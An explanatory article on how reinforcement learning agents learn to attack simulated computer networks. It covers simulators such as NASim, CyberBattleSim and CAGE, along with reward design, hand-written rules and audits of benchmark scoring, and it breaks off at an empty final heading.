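# Reinforcement learning agents in simulated cyber attacks, and how hand-written rules change what they learn

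## How does a reinforcement learning agent learn to attack a simulated network?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Since the late 2010s, researchers have used it to train agents that attack simulated computer networks. Without being shown a correct attack beforehand, the agent learns to find machines, exploit their weaknesses and work its way to a target. The stated purpose is mostly defensive. Companies pay security professionals, who are scarce, to carry out such attacks by hand, and an automated attacker could test networks more often. The work also bears on how soon software might attack real networks without human direction. For many of these agents, people write rules that steer the learning, for instance by forbidding an attack on a machine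 the agent has not yet found. These rules can make the resulting behaviour better or worse.

### Penetration tests and the order of an attack

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, meant to find its weaknesses. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) divides the usual test into five phases. The tester looks for machines and the services running on them, scans for known weaknesses, uses an exploit (a program or data that takes advantage of a weakness) to get in, and then escalates privileges, moving from an ordinary user's rights towards an administrator's. Finally, the tester writes a report with recommendations. In practice the earlier phases repeat. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2018) describes a loop in which each newly controlled machine becomes the starting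 point for gathering information about the next. Moving from machine to machine inside a network is called lateral movement.

The common vocabulary for these steps is ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. A tactic in ATT&CK is the attacker's reason for an action, such as "Credential Access" (stealing account names and passwords), and a technique is a way to achieve it. The October 2026 version for company networks contains 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Older papers list 14 tactics because MITRE split "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" in April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, spring edition, 2026).

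The simulators cover a fairly small part of this catalogue. *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026) includes scanning, exploitation and privilege escalation, but leaves out persistence (keeping a foothold), the removal of stolen data, and any detection or response by a defender. An agent that "solves" such a network has therefore completed only the middle part of a real attack.

### The learning problem on a small network

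Suppose a network has two machines. A web server is reachable from the internet, and a database server accepts connections only from the web server. The database server holds sensitive documents, so the agent earns 100 points for capturing it.

The state is everything relevant about the network at a given moment: which services each machine runs, which machines the attacker can reach, and which it already controls. An observation is the part of the state the agent sees, such as the result of its last scan. An action pairs an operation with a target, for example "scan the web server". Schwartz defines the reward as the value of any newly compromised machine minus a penalty for the action. In one of his examples, the penalty is 1 point for a scan and 3 for an exploit, which works with probability 0.8. An episode is one attempt, which starts with the agent knowing nothing about the network and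 ends when it captures the target or runs out of steps. The simulator then resets the network. Training produces a policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$.

With those costs, a clean attack on the two machines consists of a scan, an exploit, another scan and another exploit, with rewards of −1, −3, −1 and +97. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected return, which adds up the rewards from step $t$ onwards:

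$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps later, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the clean attack has a return of −1 − 2.7 − 0.81 + 70.71, or about 66.2. If the first exploit fails once and the agent repeats it successfully, the return drops to about 56.8. The failed attempt carries a penalty of only 3 points, but it also delays the final reward by one step. Discounting therefore favours short attacks even when the penalties for actions are small.

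How does the agent find the good sequence? Schwartz used Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms. It keeps a table of numbers $Q(s,a)$, each an estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every action the algorithm corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right)$$

The new state is $s'$, and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the highest estimate among the actions available there. The expression in parentheses is the difference between the old estimate and an updated one, which combines the reward just received with that highest estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of the difference to correct in each update. During training the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one so that it can discover alternatives.

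Suppose every entry starts at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the agent happens to complete the clean attack in its first episode. The entry for the final exploit rises to 9.7. The entry for the scan just before it falls to −0.1, because the agent had not yet received the reward for the exploit when it updated that entry. When the agent passes through the same states in a second episode, the scan's entry rises to about 0.68. The entries for the two earlier actions take more episodes to rise. The effect of the reward spreads backwards gradually, so a long attack needs many successful episodes before its first step looks worthwhile.

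A table also quickly becomes too large to be practical. Schwartz's agent records each service on each machine as present, absent or unknown, so 10 machines and 10 services give $3^{100}$ combinations, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. Deep RL replaces the table with a neural network, which can give sensible estimates for situations that weren't in its training.

The two most widely used algorithms in this field use the neural network differently. As in Q-learning, a deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of every action from the observation, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. DQN trains on stored experience, using each recorded action many times. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the policy directly. Its network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the expected return. After a batch of experience, PPO raises the probability of actions that turned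 out better than expected and lowers the rest. A limit, typically about 20 per cent, removes the incentive to change any probability further in one update. PPO then discards the batch, so it usually needs more fresh experience than DQN, which matters less when the simulator is fast. Many of the studies reviewed in *A Layered Reference Model for Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning* (Cody, 2022) used DQN. By 2026, Simon and colleagues were calling PPO the "de facto choice".

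### From attack graphs to learning without a model

The formulas above assume that the agent knows which state it is in. Researchers call this a Markov decision process (MDP), in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the agent does not need memory. But attackers usually discover a network's layout gradually and do not know what a machine runs until they scan it. When part of the state is hidden, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Two networks that require different attacks can then look identical to the agent, which can tell them apart only by using the results of its earlier actions.

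Early work on automated attacks assumed full knowledge of the network, which is needed to draw an attack graph. Such a graph links the possible conditions of a system by the exploits that lead from one to another, and an attack is a path through it. *Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) traces the idea to 1998. Graphs that list every state grow exponentially with the number of machines. Cody recounts that later methods reduced this to polynomial growth by assuming that an attacker never loses a privilege once gained. From 2010, the company Core Security sold a tool that fed the same kind of information to a general-purpose planning program. To handle missing knowledge, the tool ran comprehensive scans first, then planned as though the most plausible configuration were the true one.

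*Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013) objects to scanning first and attacking afterwards because scans leave some uncertainty, take time and generate network traffic. A good attacker should therefore decide which scans are worth making, and when. *Automated planning for remote penetration testing* (2009) had already applied POMDP techniques to test plans for unknown machines, but the 2013 paper works out the formulation in full. It places the uncertainty in the state of the machine. The attacker does not know the machine's configuration, which determines whether a given exploit works.

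The attacker's knowledge is then a belief $b$, a probability for each possible state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)} \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

$T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action turns state $s$ into $s'$, $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of seeing $o$ in that new state, and the denominator makes the beliefs add up to one. In the paper's example, a single machine runs one of two versions of Windows, and a certain port is closed, open with nothing relevant behind it, open with a vulnerable service, or open with a service that is not vulnerable. This gives eight possible configurations, each with probability 1/8. A scan that identifies the operating system leaves four configurations at 1/4 each. Finding the port open leaves six of the eight at 1/6 each. A failed exploit rules out only one and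 leaves seven at 1/7 each, so attacking without scanning first is a poor way to gather information, although a successful exploit identifies the configuration immediately.

Whether to scan first depends on how long the scan takes and how likely each possible configuration of the target is. In another example, Sarraute and colleagues gave the planner four exploits and a target that was probably running Windows. The resulting policy checked one port and, if it was open, launched the Windows exploit immediately. Identifying the operating system first would have taken more time than the information was worth.

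With eight machines and one target application on each, the model had 6,562 states, and the solver ran out of memory while reading the file. The computer had only 3 GB of memory, but running time grew exponentially with the number of machines, so better hardware would have allowed only a few more machines. The same team, Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, responded in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* by splitting the network into smaller problems. It was also unclear where the initial probabilities should come from, a question Hoffmann still considered wide open in 2015.

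As a middle ground, Hoffmann proposed an MDP that ignores configurations and gives each exploit a fixed chance of success. This takes far less computation to solve, but he acknowledged its drawbacks. A failed exploit no longer changes the odds for similar exploits. More seriously, an agent can repeat a failing exploit until it works, whereas a real exploit that has failed against an unchanged machine will usually fail again. He suggested allowing each exploit only once per target.

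In 2018, Schwartz published what he believed was the first application of RL to automated penetration testing. He argued that an accurate model of what each exploit will do is hard to build and harder to maintain, because software and exploits change constantly. An RL agent doesn't need such a model because it learns by interacting with its environment, given only a way of representing the state, a list of actions and a reward. The agents in his simulator found optimal attack paths on small networks.

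I think this argument is right about the agent and easy to over-read about the whole experiment.

The agent doesn't need an outcome model, but the simulator still does. Schwartz had to give every exploit a success probability, by default sampled to match published ratings of attack complexity, and these probabilities determine how often the agent's attempts succeed. The dice-rolling problem also returns, because the agent can simply retry a failed exploit, as in the two-machine example. Training on real machines would avoid both problems but is hardly feasible. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) write in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* that defending agents, which learn by the same mechanism, need thousands to millions of rounds of training, with a full reset of the network after each.

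When researchers moved to learning, they also paid less attention to hidden state for some years. Of the 12 studies in Cody's table, 11 treat the network as fully observable. More recent work has returned to the POMDP, usually without computing beliefs explicitly. Instead, designers add the accumulated results of past scans to each new observation, or use a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next.

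### Why trial and error struggles

Three features of the problem make learning slow, and they are the main reason for adding hand-written rules. One is the number of actions. In NASimJax it is

$$|\mathcal{A}| = N_h \times \big(|\mathcal{A}_{\text{scan}}| + |\text{OS}| \times (|V_{\text{svc}}| + |V_{\text{proc}}|)\big)$$

where $N_h$ is the number of machines, $|\mathcal{A}_{\text{scan}}|$ the number of scan types, $|\text{OS}|$ the number of operating systems, and the last two terms count the vulnerable services and processes. With 4 scans, 2 operating systems, 5 services and 5 processes, a network of 5 machines gives 120 actions and one of 40 machines gives 960. At any moment most of them are useless, because the agent has not found the target yet or the exploit is for a different operating system.

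Rewards are also rare. An agent choosing at random among 960 actions needs 960 attempts on average to hit one particular action, so it needs nearly 4,000 to complete a chain of four, even if every exploit works first time. Until then it mostly receives small penalties, from which it can learn little except that actions reduce its reward. NASimJax makes rewards more frequent by adding a bonus for each newly discovered machine, which already builds in a human judgment about what counts as progress.

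Hidden state makes both problems worse because a failure can have several causes. The service may be absent, a firewall may be blocking the connection, or the exploit may have failed by chance. Schwartz's agent never sees the firewall settings and has to infer them from what succeeds and fails. If the simulator generates a new network for every episode, as the one in Simon and colleagues' 2025 study does, memorising the answer for one network doesn't help with the next.

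A human tester already knows much of what the agent spends these episodes learning. For example, the tester knows that an exploit for one operating system will not work on another, and that a web server with no valuable data may still be worth capturing because it connects to other machines. An if-then rule can give the agent that knowledge before its first episode.

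## What do the attack simulators model, and what do their scores measure?

Every simulator already contains a good deal of expert knowledge. Its designers decide when an exploit works, what a scan reveals and how many points a captured machine is worth. These decisions shape what an agent learns, even one trained "without expert rules".

### Scans and exploits in NASim

The most widely used simulator for agents that attack networks is the Network Attack Simulator (NASim), which Schwartz and a colleague released in 2019. NASim represents each host as a row of numbers. Some record the host's address, operating system, services, processes and value. The rest record the attacker's level of access and whether it has discovered the host, can reach it and has compromised it. The agent's actions can change only this second group, so it cannot, for instance, crash a service by accident.

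The agent has four scans (for operating systems, services, processes and further machines) and two kinds of attack. An exploit needs a particular combination of operating system and service, and gives the agent an ordinary user's rights. Privilege escalation needs a particular combination of operating system and process, and gives the agent full control (root). The simulator first checks an action's preconditions. The agent must be able to reach the target, and it needs user rights to scan for processes and root to scan for further machines. If the preconditions are met, a scan always succeeds, while an attack succeeds with a fixed probability, which Simon and colleagues set at 0.9 in StochNASim, their 2025 extension of NASim.

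After each action, the agent sees only the result of that action. A service appears as a zero whether a scan has shown it to be absent or the agent has never looked for it. Without a record of its earlier actions, the agent cannot tell which scans it has already done. An episode ends when the agent has root access on all the sensitive hosts. StochNASim has two sensitive hosts, worth 100 points each.

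NASim keeps the same network throughout training, whereas StochNASim changes it, using networks of 5 to 8 hosts. NASimJax, which Simon and colleagues built in 2026, runs up to 80 times as fast as the older simulator and generates networks of up to 40 hosts. Its generator distributes vulnerable software at random, then adds more wherever the network would otherwise be impossible to solve. Every sensitive host ends up with a vulnerable service and a vulnerable process, but an ordinary host may run no exploitable software, in which case every attack on it fails.

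### Stolen credentials in CyberBattleSim

Microsoft released CyberBattleSim in 2021 to study lateral movement after a break-in, so the attacker controls one machine from the start. Each machine, or node, has a value, named properties (such as its software) and a set of planted vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability has a probability of success, an outcome, and a precondition written as a logical formula over the node's properties. The outcome may be a leaked password, the discovery of another node, or control of the node itself. The simulator runs no exploit code, which Microsoft regarded as a safeguard as well as a convenience, because nobody can apply the trained agents directly to real systems.

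The attacker can exploit a weakness on a node it controls, exploit one on another node, or connect to another node with a stolen credential. According to *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021), a connection succeeds only if the attacker has discovered the target, the port matches a running service, and the credential belongs to that target. The attacker sees the nodes, properties and credentials it has found so far. It earns the value of each node it captures and, according to *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), loses points for attempting something impossible.

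To connect, the agent has to choose a starting node, a target node, a port and a credential. With $N$ nodes, $P$ ports and $C$ credentials, the number of possible connections is

$$|\mathcal{A}_{\text{connect}}| = N \times (N-1) \times P \times C$$

The *graph wrapper* in CyberBattleSim's code has default limits of 22 nodes and 22 credentials. If we assume five ports, that gives 22 × 21 × 5 × 22 = 50,820 connections. A code update titled *Stable-baselines3 agent working* also includes connections from a node to itself, which raises the total to 53,240.

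If the agent controls three nodes and holds one credential, which opens one port on one other node, at most three of the 50,820 connections will succeed. Doubling the network's nodes and credentials raises the number of connections to 416,240. A NASim network of 22 hosts has only 528 actions, with the same numbers of scans, services and processes as in the earlier NASimJax example. A NASim action does not specify a starting machine or a credential.

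### Scripted attackers in the CAGE challenges

CybORG is a simulator for both attacking and defending agents, best known for the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions. In CAGE 2 (2022) and CAGE 4 (2024), competitors supply the defender, or blue agent, while the attacker, or red agent, follows a script. The scores therefore measure how well the defender performs. They are still useful here because defending agents learn by the same mechanism as attacking agents, and the red agent's actions closely resemble those in NASim.

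The CAGE 2 network has 13 hosts in three subnets. The red agent looks for hosts, scans them for services, exploits a service, escalates its privileges and then disrupts a critical server with an action called Impact. A successful exploit usually gives user access and sometimes full control. One scripted red agent, B-line, is given part of the network's layout in advance and takes the shortest path to the critical server. Another, Meander, starts without this information and tries to compromise the whole network on the way.

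The blue agent sees 52 bits, four for each host, which indicate recent attacker activity and the attacker's level of access. It can analyse a host, remove an intruder with user access, restore the host to a clean state or set up a decoy service. Its reward consists entirely of penalties, so a perfect score is zero. *SoK*, a survey of deep RL in security by McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), lists the penalties for MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2 that also fixes bugs. The agent loses 0.1 points per step for a compromised user host, and 1 point per step for a compromised enterprise host or the critical server. It also loses 10 points for each successful Impact and 1 for each restore.

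CAGE 4 has several blue agents and randomises the hosts and services. Actions can take more than one step, and the red agent has a choice of scans. According to the competition's description, *cage challenge 4*, the aggressive scan is faster but more likely to raise an alert. The red agent's script is a table of probabilities, which *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) reproduces. The agent picks a host, then chooses an action using the probabilities for the stage its attack has reached there. If it has root but has not yet searched the surrounding subnet, it searches with probability 0.5, launches Impact with 0.25 and degrades the host's services with 0.25. These probabilities stay the same whatever the blue agents do.

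### Real commands in CyGIL and stolen data in NetSecGame

*CyGIL* (Li, Fayad and Taylor, 2021) is an emulation, so its hosts are virtual machines running real software. It connects an RL agent to CALDERA, a MITRE tool that automates attack exercises. The agent has more than 270 actions to choose from against Windows systems and more than 180 against Linux. CyGIL does not need a success probability for these actions, because each command either works on the virtual machine or fails.

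CyGIL extracts facts from each command's output and shows them to the agent mostly as zeros and ones. The agent sees that it has found a user account, for example, but not the account's name. Li and colleagues withhold such details because a policy that depended on a particular name or address could fail after a trivial change. The facts the agent has gathered also determine its reward.

NetSecGame extends the simulated attack to data theft. The attacker can scan a network, find the services or data on a host, exploit a service, or copy data to another machine it controls. It sees the networks, hosts, services, data and firewall blocks it has discovered, and can choose only actions that refer to things it already knows. The firewall also limits which machines can communicate. An example configuration supplied with NetSecGame awards 100 points for success and deducts 1 point for each step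 and 10 for failure.

In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) count 1,034 actions in a scenario with 11 hosts, 4 networks, 13 services and 5 items of data. These are 44 network scans, 242 searches for services or data, 143 exploits and 605 ways to copy data. They assume that between 10 and 100 of these actions are valid at a typical moment.

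### The rules that designers have already written

The preconditions in these simulators are if-then rules. In NASim, for example, privilege escalation fails on a host if the agent lacks user rights there. An agent can learn this from failed attempts, or the designers can remove the action from its choices when the precondition is not met. NetSecGame removes actions that refer to unknown objects. NASimJax removes attacks on undiscovered or unreachable hosts, and attacks that do not fit the host's operating system and software. If the check for fit uses the host's true configuration, the agent can infer from the remaining actions what it would otherwise need a scan to find out.

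Reward values are rules as well, though their effect is harder to see. In StochNASim, the agent gains 5 points when it escalates its privileges on an ordinary host. The exploit and the escalation each deduct 3 points, so capturing the host loses at least 1 point even if both work the first time. Even without an explicit rule against it, the agent therefore has no reason to capture an ordinary host unless doing so helps it reach a sensitive host or discover more machines. If an ordinary host were worth 20 points, the agent would have a reason to capture it for its own sake.

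C-CyberBattleSim, a successor to Microsoft's simulator, goes much further. It penalizes attacks on nodes the agent already owns, scans of closed ports and attempts to gain privileges the agent already has (*Threat Models and Reward Function*). It also takes each attack's probability of success from a published rating of the vulnerability's "attack complexity" (*POMDP Formulation*). The designers have therefore used expert judgments both to set how likely an attack is to succeed and to discourage wasted actions.

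*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, April 2026) draws on a workshop with 25 specialists from universities, companies and governments. It recommends removing impossible actions, because attempting them wastes training time. But it advises against putting detailed tactical advice into the reward, because an agent may collect the points without achieving the goal. The recommendations concern defending agents and rest on experience rather than a new experiment, but the reasoning applies equally to attackers.

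### How much of the behaviour has any effect?

A defender can score well while taking many actions that achieve nothing. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) examined the defenders that finished first and third in CAGE 2. They ran each defender against B-line, Meander and an inactive attacker, in episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps, with 1,000 episodes for every combination. They also recorded each host's true state at every step to check whether each action changed anything.

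Several important actions had no effect between 40 and 99 per cent of the times they were used. About 56 per cent of the winning defender's actions were attempts to remove intruders, but fewer than one in 200 of those attempts (0.26 per cent of all its actions) targeted a host with a removable intruder. When either defender restored a host, the intruder had only user access in roughly 65 to 70 per cent of cases. Removing the intruder would have worked just as well in those cases, without the penalty for restoring.

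The scripted attackers also wasted actions. About 40 per cent of their service scans targeted hosts they had already scanned, and 40 to 45 per cent of their privilege escalations targeted hosts they already fully controlled. After a failed exploit, they tended to try the same one again.

An action can be reasonable even if it has no effect. A defender that is unsure whether an intruder is present may try to remove one as a precaution, and CAGE 2 imposes no penalty for this beyond the lost turn. The low figure for removals therefore reflects the reward function as much as the agent. The attackers' wasted moves are harder to justify because they come from the script, and these defenders earned their scores against an opponent that wasted many of its moves.

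Learned attackers could have the same problem. NASim subtracts from the reward for every action, which discourages repetition, but the success rate alone would not show whether the attackers had avoided it. Claypoole and colleagues' method would also work for learned attackers, because the true state is always available in a simulator.

### What goes into a score?

Rice and colleagues' November 2026 audit of CAGE 4 found that a score can change greatly while events on the network stay exactly the same. They reran KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders that other studies use as reference points. KEEP scored −191.34, close to the published −193.68, and H-MARL Expert scored −131.34, close to the published −129.53. They then examined where the lost points came from.

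If a blue agent receives a new order while it is still carrying out the last one, the simulator discards the new order without an error message. It still deducts a point for every order to restore a host, including the discarded ones. The challenge's published reward tables do not mention this penalty. Both defenders, H-MARL and KEEP, contain code that checks whether an agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off the check in H-MARL, its score fell by 145.98 points per episode, although the simulator executed the same actions at every step. KEEP lost 99.58 points, nearly all from the same penalty.

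The penalty for restoring hosts also matters in ordinary runs with the check switched on. It accounts for 41.4 per cent of KEEP's lost points, and for 40.3 of the 50.89 points that separate KEEP from H-MARL. Most of the apparent difference in defensive skill therefore comes from how many restores each defender orders. Some penalty is reasonable because restoring a host disrupts its users, but the leaderboard does not show how much of the gap it causes.

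Chance also has a large effect on scores. The evaluation script fixes the random numbers that generate the network, but not those the policy uses to choose its actions. Rice and colleagues attribute 88.9 per cent of the variation between KEEP's episodes to the policy's random choices (uncertainty interval 71.6 to 99.8 per cent). Evaluations of the same policy on the same 100 networks differed by up to 14.9 points, which is more than the 4.65 points between first and second place on the leaderboard.

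Scores also vary with the random seed used in training. Three runs of a repaired version of KEEP's training procedure that differed only in their seeds produced average scores from −316.72 to −189.97. Rice and colleagues also checked five published tables that compare a new method with one of the reference defenders. None gave enough information about the evaluation to make its numbers comparable.

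Papers disagree about how many actions the blue agent can choose from in MiniCAGE. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) lists 145, the same number that *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) gives for the original challenge, while McFadden and colleagues list 53. Four actions on each of 13 hosts, plus doing nothing, makes 53, so they probably counted all types of decoy as one action. An agent with 53 choices has an easier learning problem than one with 145, and a comparison of their scores would have to allow for that.

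### Fixed opponents and fixed turns

Some scores also depend on conditions that no real network would guarantee. In the original CAGE 2, the defender moves before the attacker in every step. McFadden and colleagues trained defenders in this order, and they scored −17.2 on average. When the attacker moved first, the same defenders scored −72.7. Defenders trained in the opposite order lost far less when the order was switched, going from −15.8 to −21.0.

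Changing the attacker lowered scores more. Defenders trained against B-line scored −19.0 against it and −104.1 against Meander. Training against a mixture improved the Meander score to −79.2 but worsened the B-line score to −40.2. In tests with both attackers, these defenders averaged −60.2, close to the −61.4 of defenders trained only against B-line.

In CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues edited the attacker's script without giving it new actions. They raised the probabilities of exploiting hosts and escalating privileges, and directed the attacker towards Impact and towards hosts it already controlled. These changes alone lowered the scores of two defenders, KEEP from −187.32 to −1,115.65 and H-MARL from −136.43 to −842.76. A defender's score in these challenges therefore measures its performance against one particular table of probabilities.

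### Which faults also affect attacker studies?

Only CAGE 4 has the unlisted penalty for the restore action. The order of turns matters only where a defender acts, so it doesn't matter in NASim or NASimJax, which have no active defender. Random variation affects attackers as it does defenders, because many attacker policies also sample their actions and their training also depends on the random seed. For an attacker, the equivalent of a defender's fixed opponent is a fixed computer network.

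McFadden and colleagues' survey gives some idea of how common such problems are. They checked 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 for 11 methodological faults, with two reviewers per paper. On average, 5.8 of the faults were present at least in part, and every paper had at least two. About two thirds of the papers did not adequately examine variation between training runs, and 60.6 per cent did not fully deal with hidden information. Only six of the papers concern penetration testing, and the survey does not publish results for individual papers, so it cannot show whether attacker studies are better or worse than the rest.

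Two of the survey's experiments involve attacking agents, which look for flaws in web applications. In the first, two agents scored almost the same on test cases that did not filter their input, finding 88.5 and 88.7 per cent of the flaws. On cases that did filter their input, the first agent found 41.1 per cent, while the second, which was trained only on unfiltered cases, found 29.8 per cent. In the other experiment, an agent received separate codes for situations that its original designers had merged into one. Its average success rate rose from 75.2 to 85.3 per cent over 20 runs, although the uncertainty intervals overlap.

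That second result illustrates a fault the survey calls "gain attribution", in which researchers credit the learned policy with an improvement that comes from information or actions its designers supplied. Half of the papers had this fault at least in part. McFadden and colleagues recommend testing an agent that acts at random in the same environment, and giving competing methods the same information and actions. This matters a great deal for attacking agents, because the simulator may guarantee that every sensitive host is vulnerable, allow unlimited retries and remove useless actions. If a study masks useless actions only for its own agent, that agent's higher score may come from the mask.

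Hicks and colleagues also object to "magic" observations, which contain information that no real tool could reliably provide. Their example is a simulator that shows the defender which hosts are compromised. NASim's scans have a milder form of this fault, because they never misidentify a service or an operating system. An attacker trained on them gets no practice handling incorrect scan results.

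## How well do agents learn to attack without expert rules?

On small simulated networks, agents find efficient attacks without tactical advice, sometimes after only seconds of training. They do much worse on networks of 40 hosts, and a trained defender can cut their scores by more than half. These results are the baseline for judging expert rules, although some agents had an action mask, which removes useless actions from their options.

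### Fixed networks and two minutes of training

Schwartz designed three networks for his 2018 experiments, each with 16 machines, five exploitable services and two sensitive machines. The agent had to capture at least three machines to get both sensitive ones. Schwartz gave it the network's layout at the start, but not which services each machine ran. The agent earned 10 points for each sensitive machine and lost 1 for every scan or exploit, so the best possible score was 17.

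Schwartz compared a DQN with two agents that used tabular Q-learning and differed only in how they explored. One sometimes took a random action, while the other favoured actions it had rarely tried. On each of three networks, each agent trained for two minutes on a laptop, then made 30 attacks of up to 500 steps. The DQN succeeded every time, and the tabular agents succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of attacks. An agent that chose every action at random succeeded in 53, 97 and 40 per cent of attacks on the three networks.

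The step limit was so generous that even random actions nearly always solved the easiest network, which makes the scores a better way to compare the agents. The random agent's best score there was −49, meaning it took 69 actions to earn its 20 points. The trained agents' best scores were 16 and 17, so they needed only three or four actions. An agent that scored 17 can't have used any scans. Because the network never changed, the agents could learn which exploit worked on each machine and skip the information gathering that a human tester would need.

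Schwartz tested how learning scaled on generated networks of 3 to 43 machines, again with two minutes of training. All three agents did at least as well as random choice on networks of up to 18 machines. On larger networks, performance fell quickly for the DQN and for the agent that favoured rarely tried actions. The tabular agent with random exploration did well on up to 33 machines, but worse than random choice on 43. It also handled up to 51 exploitable services on an 18-machine network, where the DQN did little better than random choice.

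The time limit explains part of this. On the 16-machine networks, the DQN completed only 4,000 to 4,600 training episodes in two minutes, while the tabular agents completed at least 170,000. Adding exploits also makes the neural network larger, which slows each step further. Schwartz expected the DQN to handle larger computer networks with more training, but he doubted that it would cope with many more exploits.

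### Remembering scan results

Simon and colleagues (2025) removed both advantages that Schwartz's agents had. StochNASim changes the network every episode, and the agent has to discover the layout. The agent chooses from 96 actions, and an agent that picks actions at random needs up to about 500 steps on average to capture both sensitive hosts.

Simon and colleagues compared five versions of PPO that differ in how they use past observations. Plain PPO has no memory. Frame-stacking shows the agent its last few observations as well as the current one. A long short-term memory (LSTM), which is a type of recurrent network, learns what information to carry forward, and a Transformer-XL learns which earlier observations to consult. The last version, called augmented observations, simply keeps a running record:

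$$O_t^{\text{aug}} = \max\left(O_{t-1}^{\text{aug}},\, O_t\right)$$

Each entry in the record $O_t^{\text{aug}}$ is the larger of its previous value and the corresponding value in the new observation $O_t$. If a scan finds a service on a host, the corresponding entry becomes 1 and stays 1 for the rest of the episode. The agent receives this record along with its latest observation.

Simon and colleagues tuned each version with 250 trials, then trained it five times for 5 million steps. The simple record in augmented observations led to the highest rewards, and that version converged after about 1 million steps, compared with 2 million for the Transformer-XL and 4 million for the others. Once trained, the versions with augmented observations, frame-stacking and the Transformer-XL needed 15 to 20 steps on average to finish an attack. The LSTM version needed almost twice as many, and plain PPO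 needed far more than the rest.

The agents took similar numbers of steps but attacked in very different ways. The Transformer-XL agent did no scanning and tried one exploit after another until something worked, then did the same with privilege escalation. The frame-stacking agent scanned a little but still tried exploits in sequence. Only the agent with augmented observations scanned systematically and then chose an attack that fitted the results.

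By a rough calculation, guessing can be as quick as scanning in StochNASim, but only because there are so few exploits to try. StochNASim has two operating systems and two services, which makes four possible exploits per host. Suppose exactly one fits and it always works. Trying them in turn takes 2.5 attempts on average and loses the agent 7.5 points. Scanning for the operating system and the service, then using the right exploit, takes three steps and loses 5 points. With five services there would be ten exploits, so guessing would take 5.5 attempts on average and lose 16.5 points, while scanning would still take three steps and lose 5.

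The agents also took advantage of a regularity in the network generator. Four of the five versions scored highest on networks of seven hosts, which Simon and colleagues attribute to the predictable position of the seventh host. Most versions did worse on networks of eight hosts, where the eighth host adds another subnet.

One experiment tested for memorisation by training the best version for a million steps on four fixed networks. It averaged 195 points on those four but failed badly on 100 new ones. The same version trained on constantly changing networks averaged 167 points on both familiar and new networks. High scores on a fixed network, including those in Schwartz's experiments, are therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to attack networks in general.

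### Networks of up to 40 hosts

NASimJax made much longer training practical by running thousands of simulations in parallel on a graphics processor, reaching 4 million steps per second. Simon and colleagues used it in 2026 to train agents for 100 million steps on networks of 16 hosts, 500 million on 26 hosts and a billion on 40 hosts. Agents choose among 256, 416 and 640 actions on these networks, respectively. The researchers compared PPO with PQN, a form of Q-learning designed for parallel simulation, and tested each on 50 networks.

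The two algorithms did about equally well on networks of 16 and 26 hosts. On 40 hosts, PQN solved about 37 per cent of the networks and PPO about 15 per cent. Simon and colleagues regard neither as a meaningful policy. Every network had a solution, and the action mask removed exploits that did not fit their targets. The task was harder than in StochNASim because the agent has to capture every sensitive host it can reach, and the generator makes about 15 per cent of hosts sensitive, or roughly six in a network of 40.

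Agents can do better than PPO's 15 per cent on networks of this size, but much depends on which networks they train on. NASimJax has a density setting, the probability that one subnet can connect to another. In sparse networks many hosts are out of reach, so attacks tend to be short. Simon and colleagues trained agents at three densities and tested each agent at five. Training density hardly mattered on networks of 16 hosts. On 26 and 40 hosts, agents trained on the sparsest networks did best at all five densities, probably because they learned short attacks before attempting long ones.

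Agents learned poorly on dense networks when every episode used a new random network. On 26 hosts, they solved an average of 29 per cent of test networks with PPO, and 19 per cent with an LSTM added. Prioritised level replay instead reuses networks where the agent's estimated regret is high, meaning the difference between the best possible return and the return the agent achieved. Agents with an LSTM solved more than 90 per cent of the same test networks when trained with prioritised level replay or either of two related methods. On 40 hosts, agents trained with prioritised level replay solved about 72 per cent, even though they had trained at the highest density.

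Adding an LSTM improved results in most of these tests, which seems to contradict the 2025 study. The results probably differ because the LSTM agent in the 2025 study had no other memory, while the agents in NASimJax also kept the running record of scan results.

### What does a defender change?

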